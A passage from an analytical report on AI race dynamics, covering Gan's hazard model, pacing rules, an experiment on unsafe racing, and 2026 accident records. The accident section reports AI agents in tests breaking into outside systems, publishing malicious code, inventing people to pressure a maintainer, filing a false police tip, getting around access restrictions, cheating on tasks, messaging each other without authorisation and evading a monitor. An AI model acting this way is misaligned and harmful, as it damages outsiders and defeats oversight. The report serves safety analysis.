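where K is the lab's compute, x is the share it puts into capability research, and φ(F) is the research productivity of a model with capability F, which rises tenfold over the takeoff period. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. At full speed, a lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. It takes about 15 months to get halfway, then covers the second half in about three.

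Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which makes all later systems safer too. The hazard rate is

[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

The part in brackets is again the state hazard plus the step hazard. At the usual 5 percent share, each month of safety research adds 0.086 to S, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A year removes about 64 percent. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so a lab that put all its compute into safety research would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

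At full speed, the danger grows much faster than the knowledge. The hazard starts at about 0.5 percent a month. By the end, one more month at the same rate would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. The last three months account for three quarters of the cumulative hazard.

### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain. In its example, three companies are at the frontier, and a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, lowers the chance of takeover to about 40 percent.

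Gan adds his own assumptions, none of which are measurements, including the compute shares, the concentration of danger near the end, and the equal split between state and step hazard.

He also uses the 40 percent figure to work out how productive safety research is. He treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which safety research continues and compute stands still. The pause adds only 0.018 to cumulative hazard, because the first systems aren't very dangerous. The knowledge gained during the year cuts later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. The total is 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 40 percent. To produce this result, safety research has to remove 8.3 percent of later hazard each month.

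This differs greatly from what the AI Futures Project proposed. Its regime would also push companies to monitor their models more closely, choose safer designs and withdraw a model that misbehaves. If some of the fall from 75 to 40 percent comes from these measures, Gan's figure overstates the effect of research time. But much of the slowdown would come late in the takeoff period, when waiting is more dangerous than at the start, so research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes to bring the risk down to 40 percent.

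### The value of a month

In the model, when a lab cuts its capability research from 50 to 25 percent of its compute, the takeoff period lengthens from 18 to 22.1 months and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 percent. Cumulative hazard falls by 0.31, or about 0.075 for each extra month. Gan calls the reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month".

At full speed, the value of a month is 8.3 percent, meaning that a lab that slows down slightly reduces H by 0.083 for each month it adds. That lowers the probability of catastrophe by about two percentage points. Reaching each level with more safety knowledge lowers H by about 0.108 per added month, while spending longer at each level raises it by about 0.026, which gives the net reduction of 0.083.

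Without safety learning, an extra month only adds risk, so its value is negative. For example, suppose a regulator limits capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and requires 25 percent for safety research, which lengthens the takeoff period to 30 months. With Gan's estimate of research productivity, the risk falls from 75 to about 16 percent, but if safety research achieves nothing, it rises to about 80 percent.

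Even when safety research is useless, delay can help if it shortens the time spent at dangerous levels. Gan finds that a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five points in this case. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels faster.

The value of a month also depends on when the month comes. If a lab stops briefly and then continues as before, the stop saves

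(knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead) − current state hazard

At the start of a full-speed takeoff, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 per month. It turns negative after 15.9 months, when the current systems are very dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

### Three labs and a common rule

Gan models a race in which three labs each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research. If none of them causes a catastrophe, one lab wins half the total value as a prize, and the three split the rest equally. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab that finishes a year before two rivals that finish at the same time has a 55 percent chance.

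Gan compares this race with a common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab so as to maximise their joint payoff.

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

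Gan chose the 18 months and 75 percent in the top row in advance, then set the importance of a head start so that the model would produce those numbers for racing labs. We therefore can't use the model to predict how fast real labs will race, and its results are in the other rows.

In the simulations, a longer race can be much safer even when every contestant adds hazard throughout. The common rule makes the takeoff period almost four times as long and cuts the risk by more than 90%. After 69 months, safety knowledge has reduced the hazard of the final systems by a factor of about 380, which far outweighs the extra exposure.

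The common rule is extremely slow because waiting reduces the labs' payoff so little in this model. They discount the future at only 3 percent a year, and their payoff leaves out what they earn from customers during the race. It also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so the 6 percent isn't necessarily the best outcome for society.

The bottom row is more relevant to a country that can't wait six years. The risk in that row is 47 percent because the labs still put only 5 percent of their compute into safety research. In the earlier example with the same research share and length of 30 months, a 25 percent safety share brought the risk down to about 16 percent.

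### The prize and the uncounted harm

Racing labs go faster than the common rule because each wants to win the prize and each counts only a third of the hazard it creates, since the other two labs bear the rest.

For a single lab, a month of delay reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 percent through discounting and 2.5 percent through worse odds of winning, or 2.75 percent in total. But the lab counts only a third of the hazard it avoids, so it accepts the delay only if a month is worth at least three times that total, about 8.3 percent. Under the common rule, all the labs arrive together and count all the hazard, so 0.25 percent is enough.

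The table shows the probability of catastrophe when Gan removes one cause or both.

| | Labs count a third of their own hazard | Labs count all of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prize depends on speed | 75% | 33% |
| Prize doesn't depend on speed | 12% | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize first lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, closing 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If we first make the labs count all their own hazard, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the gap. On average over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

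The order in which the two causes are removed matters because they multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm needs three times as much benefit from delay before it will give up any advantage, including its chance at the prize. A claim that competition for the prize causes 91 percent of the problem is therefore true for only one order.

In principle, open source would remove both causes. If every lab published its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead, and any lab's advance would move the whole industry's frontier and bring all the resulting hazard. Gan finds that labs would then voluntarily choose the common rule's pace. But labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

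### More labs, one careful lab and more safety research

In Gan's main version, in which the labs share a fixed industry hazard, having two labs instead of three lengthens the race to 27.7 months and lowers the risk to 53 percent. With four or five labs, each puts all the compute it can into capability research. The race then takes 14.6 months, and the risk is 81 percent.

If each lab instead has its own fixed hazard, adding labs doesn't always make them go faster. By Gan's formulas, each lab would put about 34 percent of its compute into capability research in a race between two or five labs, and 50 percent in a race between three. The total risk would still rise from about 56 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 87 percent with five.

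A single careful lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of three labs cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06 percent, the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three. Most of the drop comes from lowering the lab's own hazard, since the risk would be 61 percent if its rivals didn't react. The rivals also slow down somewhat, cutting their research share from 50 to 35 percent, because each is now more likely to win anyway and has less to gain from extra speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, a firm that stops alone doesn't reduce the hazard while its rival is advancing the frontier.

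Labs also respond to better safety by racing harder. If every lab must put 25 percent of its compute into safety research, they all raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute by taking it from customers, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would be 63 percent at the old speed, but the labs speed up and the risk is 66 percent.

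On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the accord could lower the risk by increasing safety effort but would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speeding up as it did before.

### If the danger is lower

The 75 percent figure is high compared with most estimates. Gan also tries 25 percent, which the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 as the probability of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates aren't directly comparable with Gan's input, which is the risk if a full-speed takeoff happens.

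With a racing risk of 25 percent, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8 percent, but a month at racing speed is worth only 1.7 percent, down from 8.3 percent. The contest for the prize also accounts for less of the gap, 69 percent if we remove it first and 20 percent if we remove it second.

If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, the labs in Gan's model won't choose the research share he assumes, however little a head start matters, because discounting and the uncounted harm alone would push them to go faster. At a full-speed risk of 10 percent, for example, the value of a month is 0.63 percent. A common rule would accept delay at 0.25 percent, but competing labs would need 0.75 percent even with no prize for speed.

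Changing the length of the takeoff period makes less difference. If full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the common rule takes 84 months and leaves a risk of 4 percent. If it lasts nine months, the same total danger is spread over half the time, so each month of exposure carries more risk. The value of a month at 50 percent research then drops to about 4.6 percent but remains positive.

### When a year of delay makes things worse

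The results are much more sensitive to the productivity of safety research and to when the delay occurs. Gan tests several pacing rules for a single lab under ten sets of assumptions about safety research and continuing danger. Three of the rules come from the AI Futures Project:

- Compute floors reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which slows capability research throughout.
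- A risk ceiling caps the monthly hazard. The lab slows down when it reaches the cap and moves the freed compute into safety research.
- An R&D-model lag allows a lab to use only older AI models for its research.

Gan adjusts each rule so that no level of capability arrives more than a year late. The table shows the change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, from 75 percent at full speed.

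| Assumption | Compute floors | Risk ceiling | R&D-model lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main scenario | −58.6 | −10.5 | −6.8 |
| Safety research half as productive | −34.7 | +20.8 | +6.4 |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | −15.3 | +24.5 | +12.1 |
| Half of safety knowledge lost as capability rises | −47.2 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive | −63.2 | −65.0 | −18.9 |
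| State hazard continues after takeoff | −64.3 | −52.3 | −29.8 |

Compute floors reduce the risk in all ten cases. They increase it only if safety research is almost useless, with its effectiveness somewhere below a quarter of Gan's estimate. At a hundredth of the estimate, the risk rises to 79.6 percent. The risk ceiling and the R&D-model lag can increase the risk at half the estimate, because they slow the lab mostly near the end, when its existing systems are most dangerous.

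Even these signs depend on what we hold fixed. For the table, Gan rescales the hazard so that the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent when research becomes less productive. If the systems instead stay as dangerous as in the main scenario, halving research productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent. The main scenario's risk ceiling then lowers that risk to 88.1 percent, although the delay is nearly 33 months.

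The AI Futures Project argues that late delay is the most valuable because the AIs are then smart enough to help with alignment and governance. In the table, the risk ceiling does slightly better than compute floors if the productivity of safety research triples as capability rises. Late delay also does well if the danger continues after takeoff, because there is then much more hazard for new knowledge to reduce.

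Another difference is that the lab in Gan's model keeps its current AI model in use while it slows down. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, a company that caught an AI model trying to sabotage its successor would have a reason to withdraw that model. Withdrawing it would reduce the state hazard, which is the main drawback of late delay in Gan's model.

### When only the leader slows down

In the simulations so far, slowing down has had no effect on foreign competitors. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country that starts six months behind the leader and races at full speed whatever the leader does. The second country does some research of its own but makes about 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader. Its safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed.

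These numbers also come partly from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because China would have less to copy as the gap closed.

Under the common rule from the domestic race, the follower would overtake the leader in under 14 months. The table shows what happens under faster rules. In the middle three columns, all danger ends when either country finishes the takeoff period, while in the last column each country remains dangerous until it finishes its own takeoff period. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts because of rounding.

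| What the leader does | Total risk | Catastrophe starts with leader | Catastrophe starts with follower | Total risk if both must finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| R&D-model lag | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Compute floors, 5% research | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Year's pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
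| Compute floors, 0.85% research | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |

The risk ceiling and the R&D-model lag would lower the leader's own risk from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent, respectively, if there were no follower, but they raise the total risk when there is one. The leader advances quickly at first, which gives the follower a lot to copy. It then slows just short of the finish, and the follower catches up at a very dangerous level of capability with much less safety knowledge. Because the danger ends only when someone finishes, the world spends extra months exposed to both countries' most dangerous systems.

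Compute floors spread the delay over the whole takeoff period, so the follower has less to copy early on and spends less time near the top before the leader finishes. The AI Futures Project prefers late delay, but it similarly acknowledges that spending more time at lower levels of capability may be better if companies can't prevent rivals from stealing or imitating their models.

The increase in global risk depends on the assumption that all danger ends when the first country finishes. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, the risk ceiling leaves the total at 99 percent and the R&D-model lag lowers it slightly. The ranking of the other rules also changes. A year's pause does little to reduce the risk, because the follower still has to pass through the most dangerous levels after the leader has finished. The slowest rule in the table gives the lowest total risk, 67 percent. It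 also slows the follower, which has less to copy, and the two countries finish together after about 47 months.

When both countries must finish, the total risk also depends heavily on the follower's safety research. With compute floors that allow 7.7 percent research, the risk is 90 percent. It would fall to 51 percent if the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, and to 35 percent if the follower kept its own slower programme but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress. If the leader raced at full speed, either change would lower the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, because the extra knowledge would have too little time to build up.

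## Experiments and accident records

Gan's simulations depend on assumptions about how labs behave in a race and how much danger their systems create during it. Researchers can study racing behaviour with experiments. The best evidence so far about the danger comes from accidents that AI developers and testers reported in 2026.

### An experiment with a private risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked people to play a short version of the race in *To regulate or not*, which Han co-wrote. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 finished. In every round, each participant chose between Safe and Unsafe development, knowing both players' previous choices, earnings and positions.

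A Safe choice moved a company forward one step and an Unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds.

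Unsafe choices could also lead to a setback, in which the winner lost everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A winner in the 90 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

These rules greatly reward a small amount of risk-taking. In a nine-round race in the 90 percent group, two participants who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and averages about 99 points. A player who chose Unsafe in all nine rounds would also win, but would average only about 12 points.

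| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played. Neither prediction held. The 60 and 90 percent groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations.

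The 10 percent group, added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. But 69 percent of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other groups. The difference in Unsafe choices was not statistically significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, other personal characteristics and the pairing of participants.

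The opponent's last choice seemed to matter more. Participants who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had chosen Unsafe in the same round. In another regression, which accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about a third higher, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

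The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26 percent. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out participants' first-round choices. After choosing Unsafe themselves, participants in the lead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. All of these analyses were exploratory, so the results need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

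The results fit the precaution channel, since one competitor's carelessness seems to encourage the other's, even when carelessness could lose them the prize. However, no participants developed the technology without a rival, so we can't tell how many of the Unsafe choices were due to competition. People may also behave differently when playing for £2 than when running a company.

The experiment can't show whether a longer race is more dangerous, because a setback can occur only at the end and never hurts the rival. As in *To regulate or not*, the risk also depends on the share of Unsafe rounds, not their number. To study race duration, researchers would need an experiment in which a disaster could strike in any round and wipe out both players' earnings. They could then compare pairs who expected a short race with pairs who expected a long one.

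Role-playing games offer earlier and weaker evidence. In Intelligence Rising, players act as leaders of governments and AI companies and make decisions about AI development over several turns. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games and concludes that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. But the games had no comparison group, and the designers decided what could go wrong, so a disaster in the game partly reflects their assumptions.

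### Accidents before the finish

In winner-only models, unfinished systems can't cause a catastrophe. None of the accidents below came close to one, but several involved AI models that their developers had not released.

The first signs of trouble in the largest case appeared in May and June 2026, when AI agents in training runs found unauthorised ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents ran on research models that OpenAI didn't plan to release. On July 4, their activity caused an outage in one of the company's internal services.

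OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test. One of the research models carried out most of the intrusion. The agents obtained some private data and login details and gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed training runs for its most advanced systems.

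The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during exercises that were supposed to be simulations. In one case, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the site hosting it took it down. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

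The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer whose approval it needed. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

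Less serious cases have occurred in other tests and in Anthropic's everyday use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, but Anthropic judged the impact minimal. The form was for a Philadelphia police tip line, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used it to submit an invented witness account of a real unsolved murder. The police did not pass it on for investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

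Public use has produced many more recorded accidents, but mostly of a different kind. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count over 1,000 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. They include self-driving car crashes, biased hiring decisions and leaks of personal data. AISI saw no clear sign that the behaviour in its tests was also happening outside them, where models normally run with more safeguards.

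The accidents in training and testing show that AI systems can harm outsiders before developers finish or release them. Two contestants, OpenAI and Anthropic, had intrusions within a few months, although at most one could have had the most advanced system at any given moment. The strongest model was not always the most harmful. Of the three models in Anthropic's July report, the oldest had the most serious impact, and Haiku 4.5 is smaller and older than Mythos 5.

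This fits an every-contestant model better than a frontier-hazard model, at least for small accidents. The same might not be true of catastrophes, which could require abilities that only the leader has. We also can't tell from these cases how dangerous trailing developers are, because OpenAI and Anthropic made all the models in the training and testing incidents. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. A developer a year behind might then have the same accidents a year later, or more of them if it takes less care.

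### Time, models or test runs

To use accident records in a model of race duration, we need to know what makes accidents more frequent. They might increase with time, the number of models or the amount of work the models do. The laboratory infection rate that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite is per person-year, so it relates accidents to the amount of work. For AI, the closest equivalent is accidents per test run.

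| Tests | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's July review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The figure of nine runs for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model's rate in AISI's tests was about 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic counted only break-ins, while AISI counted any action that went beyond the exercise and affected outsiders. The conditions also differed. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and errors in the instructions led some of them to treat the task as having no permitted solution.

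Tasks that the models had never solved also played a part at OpenAI. Its test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. The number of runs or models alone is therefore a poor measure of exposure, because a developer could run a million easy tests without an incident and then have several incidents in its first hundred hard tests.

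The runs were not independent either, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one of AISI's agents had left online. We therefore can't infer from nine bad runs out of 43 how likely a single run would be to go wrong by itself.

If accidents are proportional to the amount of work, doing the same work in less time doesn't lower the risk. For example, at the rate in Anthropic's July review, a developer that needs 100,000 test runs to finish can expect about four bad runs whether it takes one year or two.

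The dates of the known accidents can't show whether time or work matters more. The accidents happened between January and July 2026, mostly in the later months, but the models were also becoming more capable, and developers only started searching their old records in late July. Nobody has published accident counts with consistent figures for time, models and use across several companies.

There is some evidence that safety learning reduces the danger from one model to the next. Anthropic simulated the test in which Mythos 5 had published the malicious package. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. More training on good behaviour may explain part of the improvement. But a simulation may be a poor guide to behaviour on the real internet, and 30 percent is still a high rate.

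Training can also make models behave worse. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the systems around a task and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during one training run that contributed to its research model. These increases look more like step hazard than state hazard.

### Delayed and missing reports

Developers often discover accidents late. Anthropic found the January break-in in August. The false police tip dates from July 18, and according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until September 28, 72 days later. At OpenAI, one team noticed some of the agents' activity in late May, but the people in charge of the response in early July did not understand its significance. The security alert that exposed the break-in came on July 19.

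With delays this long, the most recent months always look safer than they were. An analyst who counted Anthropic's break-ins at the end of June 2026 would have found none, although at least two had already happened.

Victims do not reliably report intrusions either. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Outsiders would probably never have learned of these cases if the company had not searched its records and published what it found.

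Searches for incidents can miss some of them. Anthropic's first review overlooked the January case because it left out some of the relevant records. The company then scanned about 481 million records from tests, training and other work, and found nothing else as serious. That is a fairly strong result for one company's own activity. Other developers may not have looked as hard, and a company that searches thoroughly and publishes the results can seem more dangerous than one that never looks.

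In July, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of severe events, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they happened outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so the bill probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report it.

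Reports can also exaggerate the number of accidents. The 19 actions AISI reported came mostly from one agent's sustained effort, and AISI does not regard them as 19 separate incidents. In the cybersecurity tests, developers had removed some of the usual safeguards and told the models to attack a target, so the accident rate was probably much higher than in ordinary use.

Even the cause of an accident can be hard to establish. In July, Anthropic described its three cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed that the real internet was a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. This changes the likely remedy, because better-sealed tests would prevent more operational failures but wouldn't correct a reckless model later used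 somewhere less secure.

### Four years without a catastrophe

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 began a period of intense competition, and no AI catastrophe has occurred in the 48 months since. If the hazard is a constant h per month, the chance of going 48 months without a catastrophe is e^(−48h).

| Constant hazard | Chance of 48 months without a catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% a month | 95% |
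| 0.5% a month | 79% |
| 1% a month | 62% |
| 3% a month | 24% |
| 6.2% a month | 5% |

To find the highest monthly hazard, h, compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence, we set the chance of 48 months without a catastrophe to 5 percent. That gives h = ln(20)/48, or about 6.2 percent a month. At that rate, the probability of a catastrophe in the next 18 months would be 67 percent. Four safe years are not enough to exclude a hazard this high, although the calculation doesn't show that it is likely.

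The record is also weak evidence for choosing between lower rates. Someone who initially thought hazards of 0.1 and 1 percent a month were equally likely would now give the higher rate a 39 percent chance. Lowering the upper limit to 1 percent a month would take 25 years without a catastrophe.

The 6.2 percent is a limit on the total hazard from all developers. If three companies contributed equally, the limit for each would be about 2.1 percent a month.

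It also assumes that the hazard has stayed the same, although AI systems have become much more capable since 2022. If the hazard has doubled every year, the limit on today's hazard is about 18 percent a month. In that case, the early years are weak evidence about the present hazard, because the systems of the time weren't very dangerous. Gan's calibration is an extreme case that puts most of the danger at the very end of the takeoff period, so his model predicts a long quiet period first.

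Human extinction poses a further difficulty because nobody could look back on a record that included it. Philosophers disagree about how much a clean record should reassure survivors.

### From minor incidents to catastrophe

There are no catastrophes to count. Estimating their number from minor incidents requires multiplying the number of incidents by the fraction that would become catastrophic. Nobody knows this fraction, and the incidents put only a loose limit on it.

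OpenAI's case, Anthropic's four break-ins and AISI's case make six serious incidents, none of which became a catastrophe. If each had the same independent chance p of becoming one, the probability that none did would be (1 − p)^6, and the 95 percent upper confidence limit on p would be 39 percent. Using the thousand or so cases in the AI Incident Database would lower the limit to 0.3 percent, but most of those cases are not comparable to these six. A biased hiring program was never going to escape human control, so the fact that it didn't is not evidence about the risk from an agent that breaks into other companies' computers.

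To cause a catastrophe, an agent would presumably also have to get past human reviewers and resist being switched off. In AISI's case, a human reviewer stopped the malicious code, and staff shut down every run within an hour of the first alert. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model had goals beyond its task or tried to avoid oversight.

Analysts sometimes estimate the chance that several layers of defence will all fail by multiplying their failure rates, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. If a reviewer and a security team each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, both will miss one in a hundred. When Anthropic tested some of its new monitoring tools on the Mythos 5 case, the tools failed to flag it because the same mistaken reasoning that accompanied the model's attack led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. If other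 defences share weaknesses like this, multiplying their failure rates would make a catastrophe look much less likely than it is.

Developers learn from minor incidents, so a rise in them doesn't necessarily mean a catastrophe is becoming more likely. After these cases, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test systems, AISI began building tools to monitor tests as they run, and Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal tests. A company that has had five small accidents and fixed the cause of each well may be safer than one with no known accidents, but it may be more dangerous if its accidents are becoming more frequent because its models are getting harder to control.

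## Proposals for a fast, decisive finish

If unfinished systems can cause a catastrophe in any month, one remedy is to shorten the race. A fast finish could also keep careless developers away from the frontier. In the three-developer example, the slow newcomer D raised the risk from 20 to 23.5 percent. If A, B or C finishes before D has a dangerous system, and D then gives up, D adds no risk. A careful developer that gets far ahead can also use the extra time to make its system safer before launch.

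Few people make this whole case. Most who call for speed worry about who will win and say little about accidents during the race.

### Fear of a rival and fear of a long race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known argument for racing in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence will give its first owner a military advantage large enough to defeat even a nuclear power, and he concludes that "the United States must win." His safety argument depends on the size of the lead. He expects the United States to rush through the most dangerous stage, when AI systems rapidly improve themselves, if it is only two months ahead of China. He argues that a two-year lead would let it give up some of that time for safety, for example by stopping for six months at a critical point.

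Aschenbrenner considers a close, very fast race the most dangerous case. He doesn't claim here that a shorter race has fewer accidents, although his paper with Trammell argues for faster technological progress on similar grounds.

Later calls for speed also focus on the rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called it "imperative" that America and its allies win. It also cites Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. Amodei has since said he would prefer a pause if all his competitors joined. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall and the same two philosophers, adds examples from 2026. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical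 rivals," and President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

For people who fear a rival's victory, slowing the rival helps as much as speeding up their own side. But those who fear accumulated hazard have reason to dislike slowing the rival, because a slower rival spends more months with dangerous systems. They would also want a quick finish even if there were no rival.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps comes closest to arguing from the length of the race, in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She sees the main danger in an "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. A faster and more transparent race would shorten that period. She fears a war rather than a laboratory accident, but the danger grows with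 time, as state hazard does.

In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is the danger, because rivalry leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Both could be right, since Kreps wants to reduce the months of exposure and Brundage expects each month to become more dangerous. But Kreps's proposal also requires the race to be transparent, and competitors usually have reasons to keep secrets. If they do, a fast race would bring the danger Brundage describes without the benefit Kreps hopes for.

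### Safety work in a fast race

A developer that uses its lead to work on safety makes the race longer. Suppose A has a finished system and a lead of more than six months, and each of the three developers still adds a hazard of 0.5 percent a month. Waiting six months to launch would add 0.09 to H. If the launch risk is 10 percent, the wait is worthwhile only if it brings that risk below 1.5 percent. If the launch risk is 30 percent, reducing it to 23 percent would be enough.

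The two safety arguments for speed are therefore in tension. The more dangerous each month is, the more danger a fast finish avoids, but the less of its lead A can safely use up. If nearly all the danger is in the launch, A can use up its lead freely, but hurrying avoided little danger and was useful only for getting ahead. Bostrom's advice to move fast and then pause involves the same trade-off.

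The leader must also be willing to wait. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced a goal of "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A government that has spent years telling voters that every month counts may find it hard to wait six months.

Advocates of speed reply that slowing AI would slow safety research too, because researchers need the most advanced models both to study and to use as research tools. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant much of this but argue that it doesn't support racing. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. AI then reaches each level of capability after less safety work, even if the models do most of that work.

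They add that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop, and a race makes stopping harder. A test that finds a model dangerous achieves little if the company releases the model anyway or immediately trains a stronger one. Methods for supervising AI that work only up to a certain level of capability also depend on someone keeping the model below that level.

These objections are strongest against a neck-and-neck race. Aschenbrenner could accept both and reply that they are reasons for the United States to seek a long lead. That reply doesn't settle whether the country can get such a lead without provoking an attack.

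### If the losers carry on

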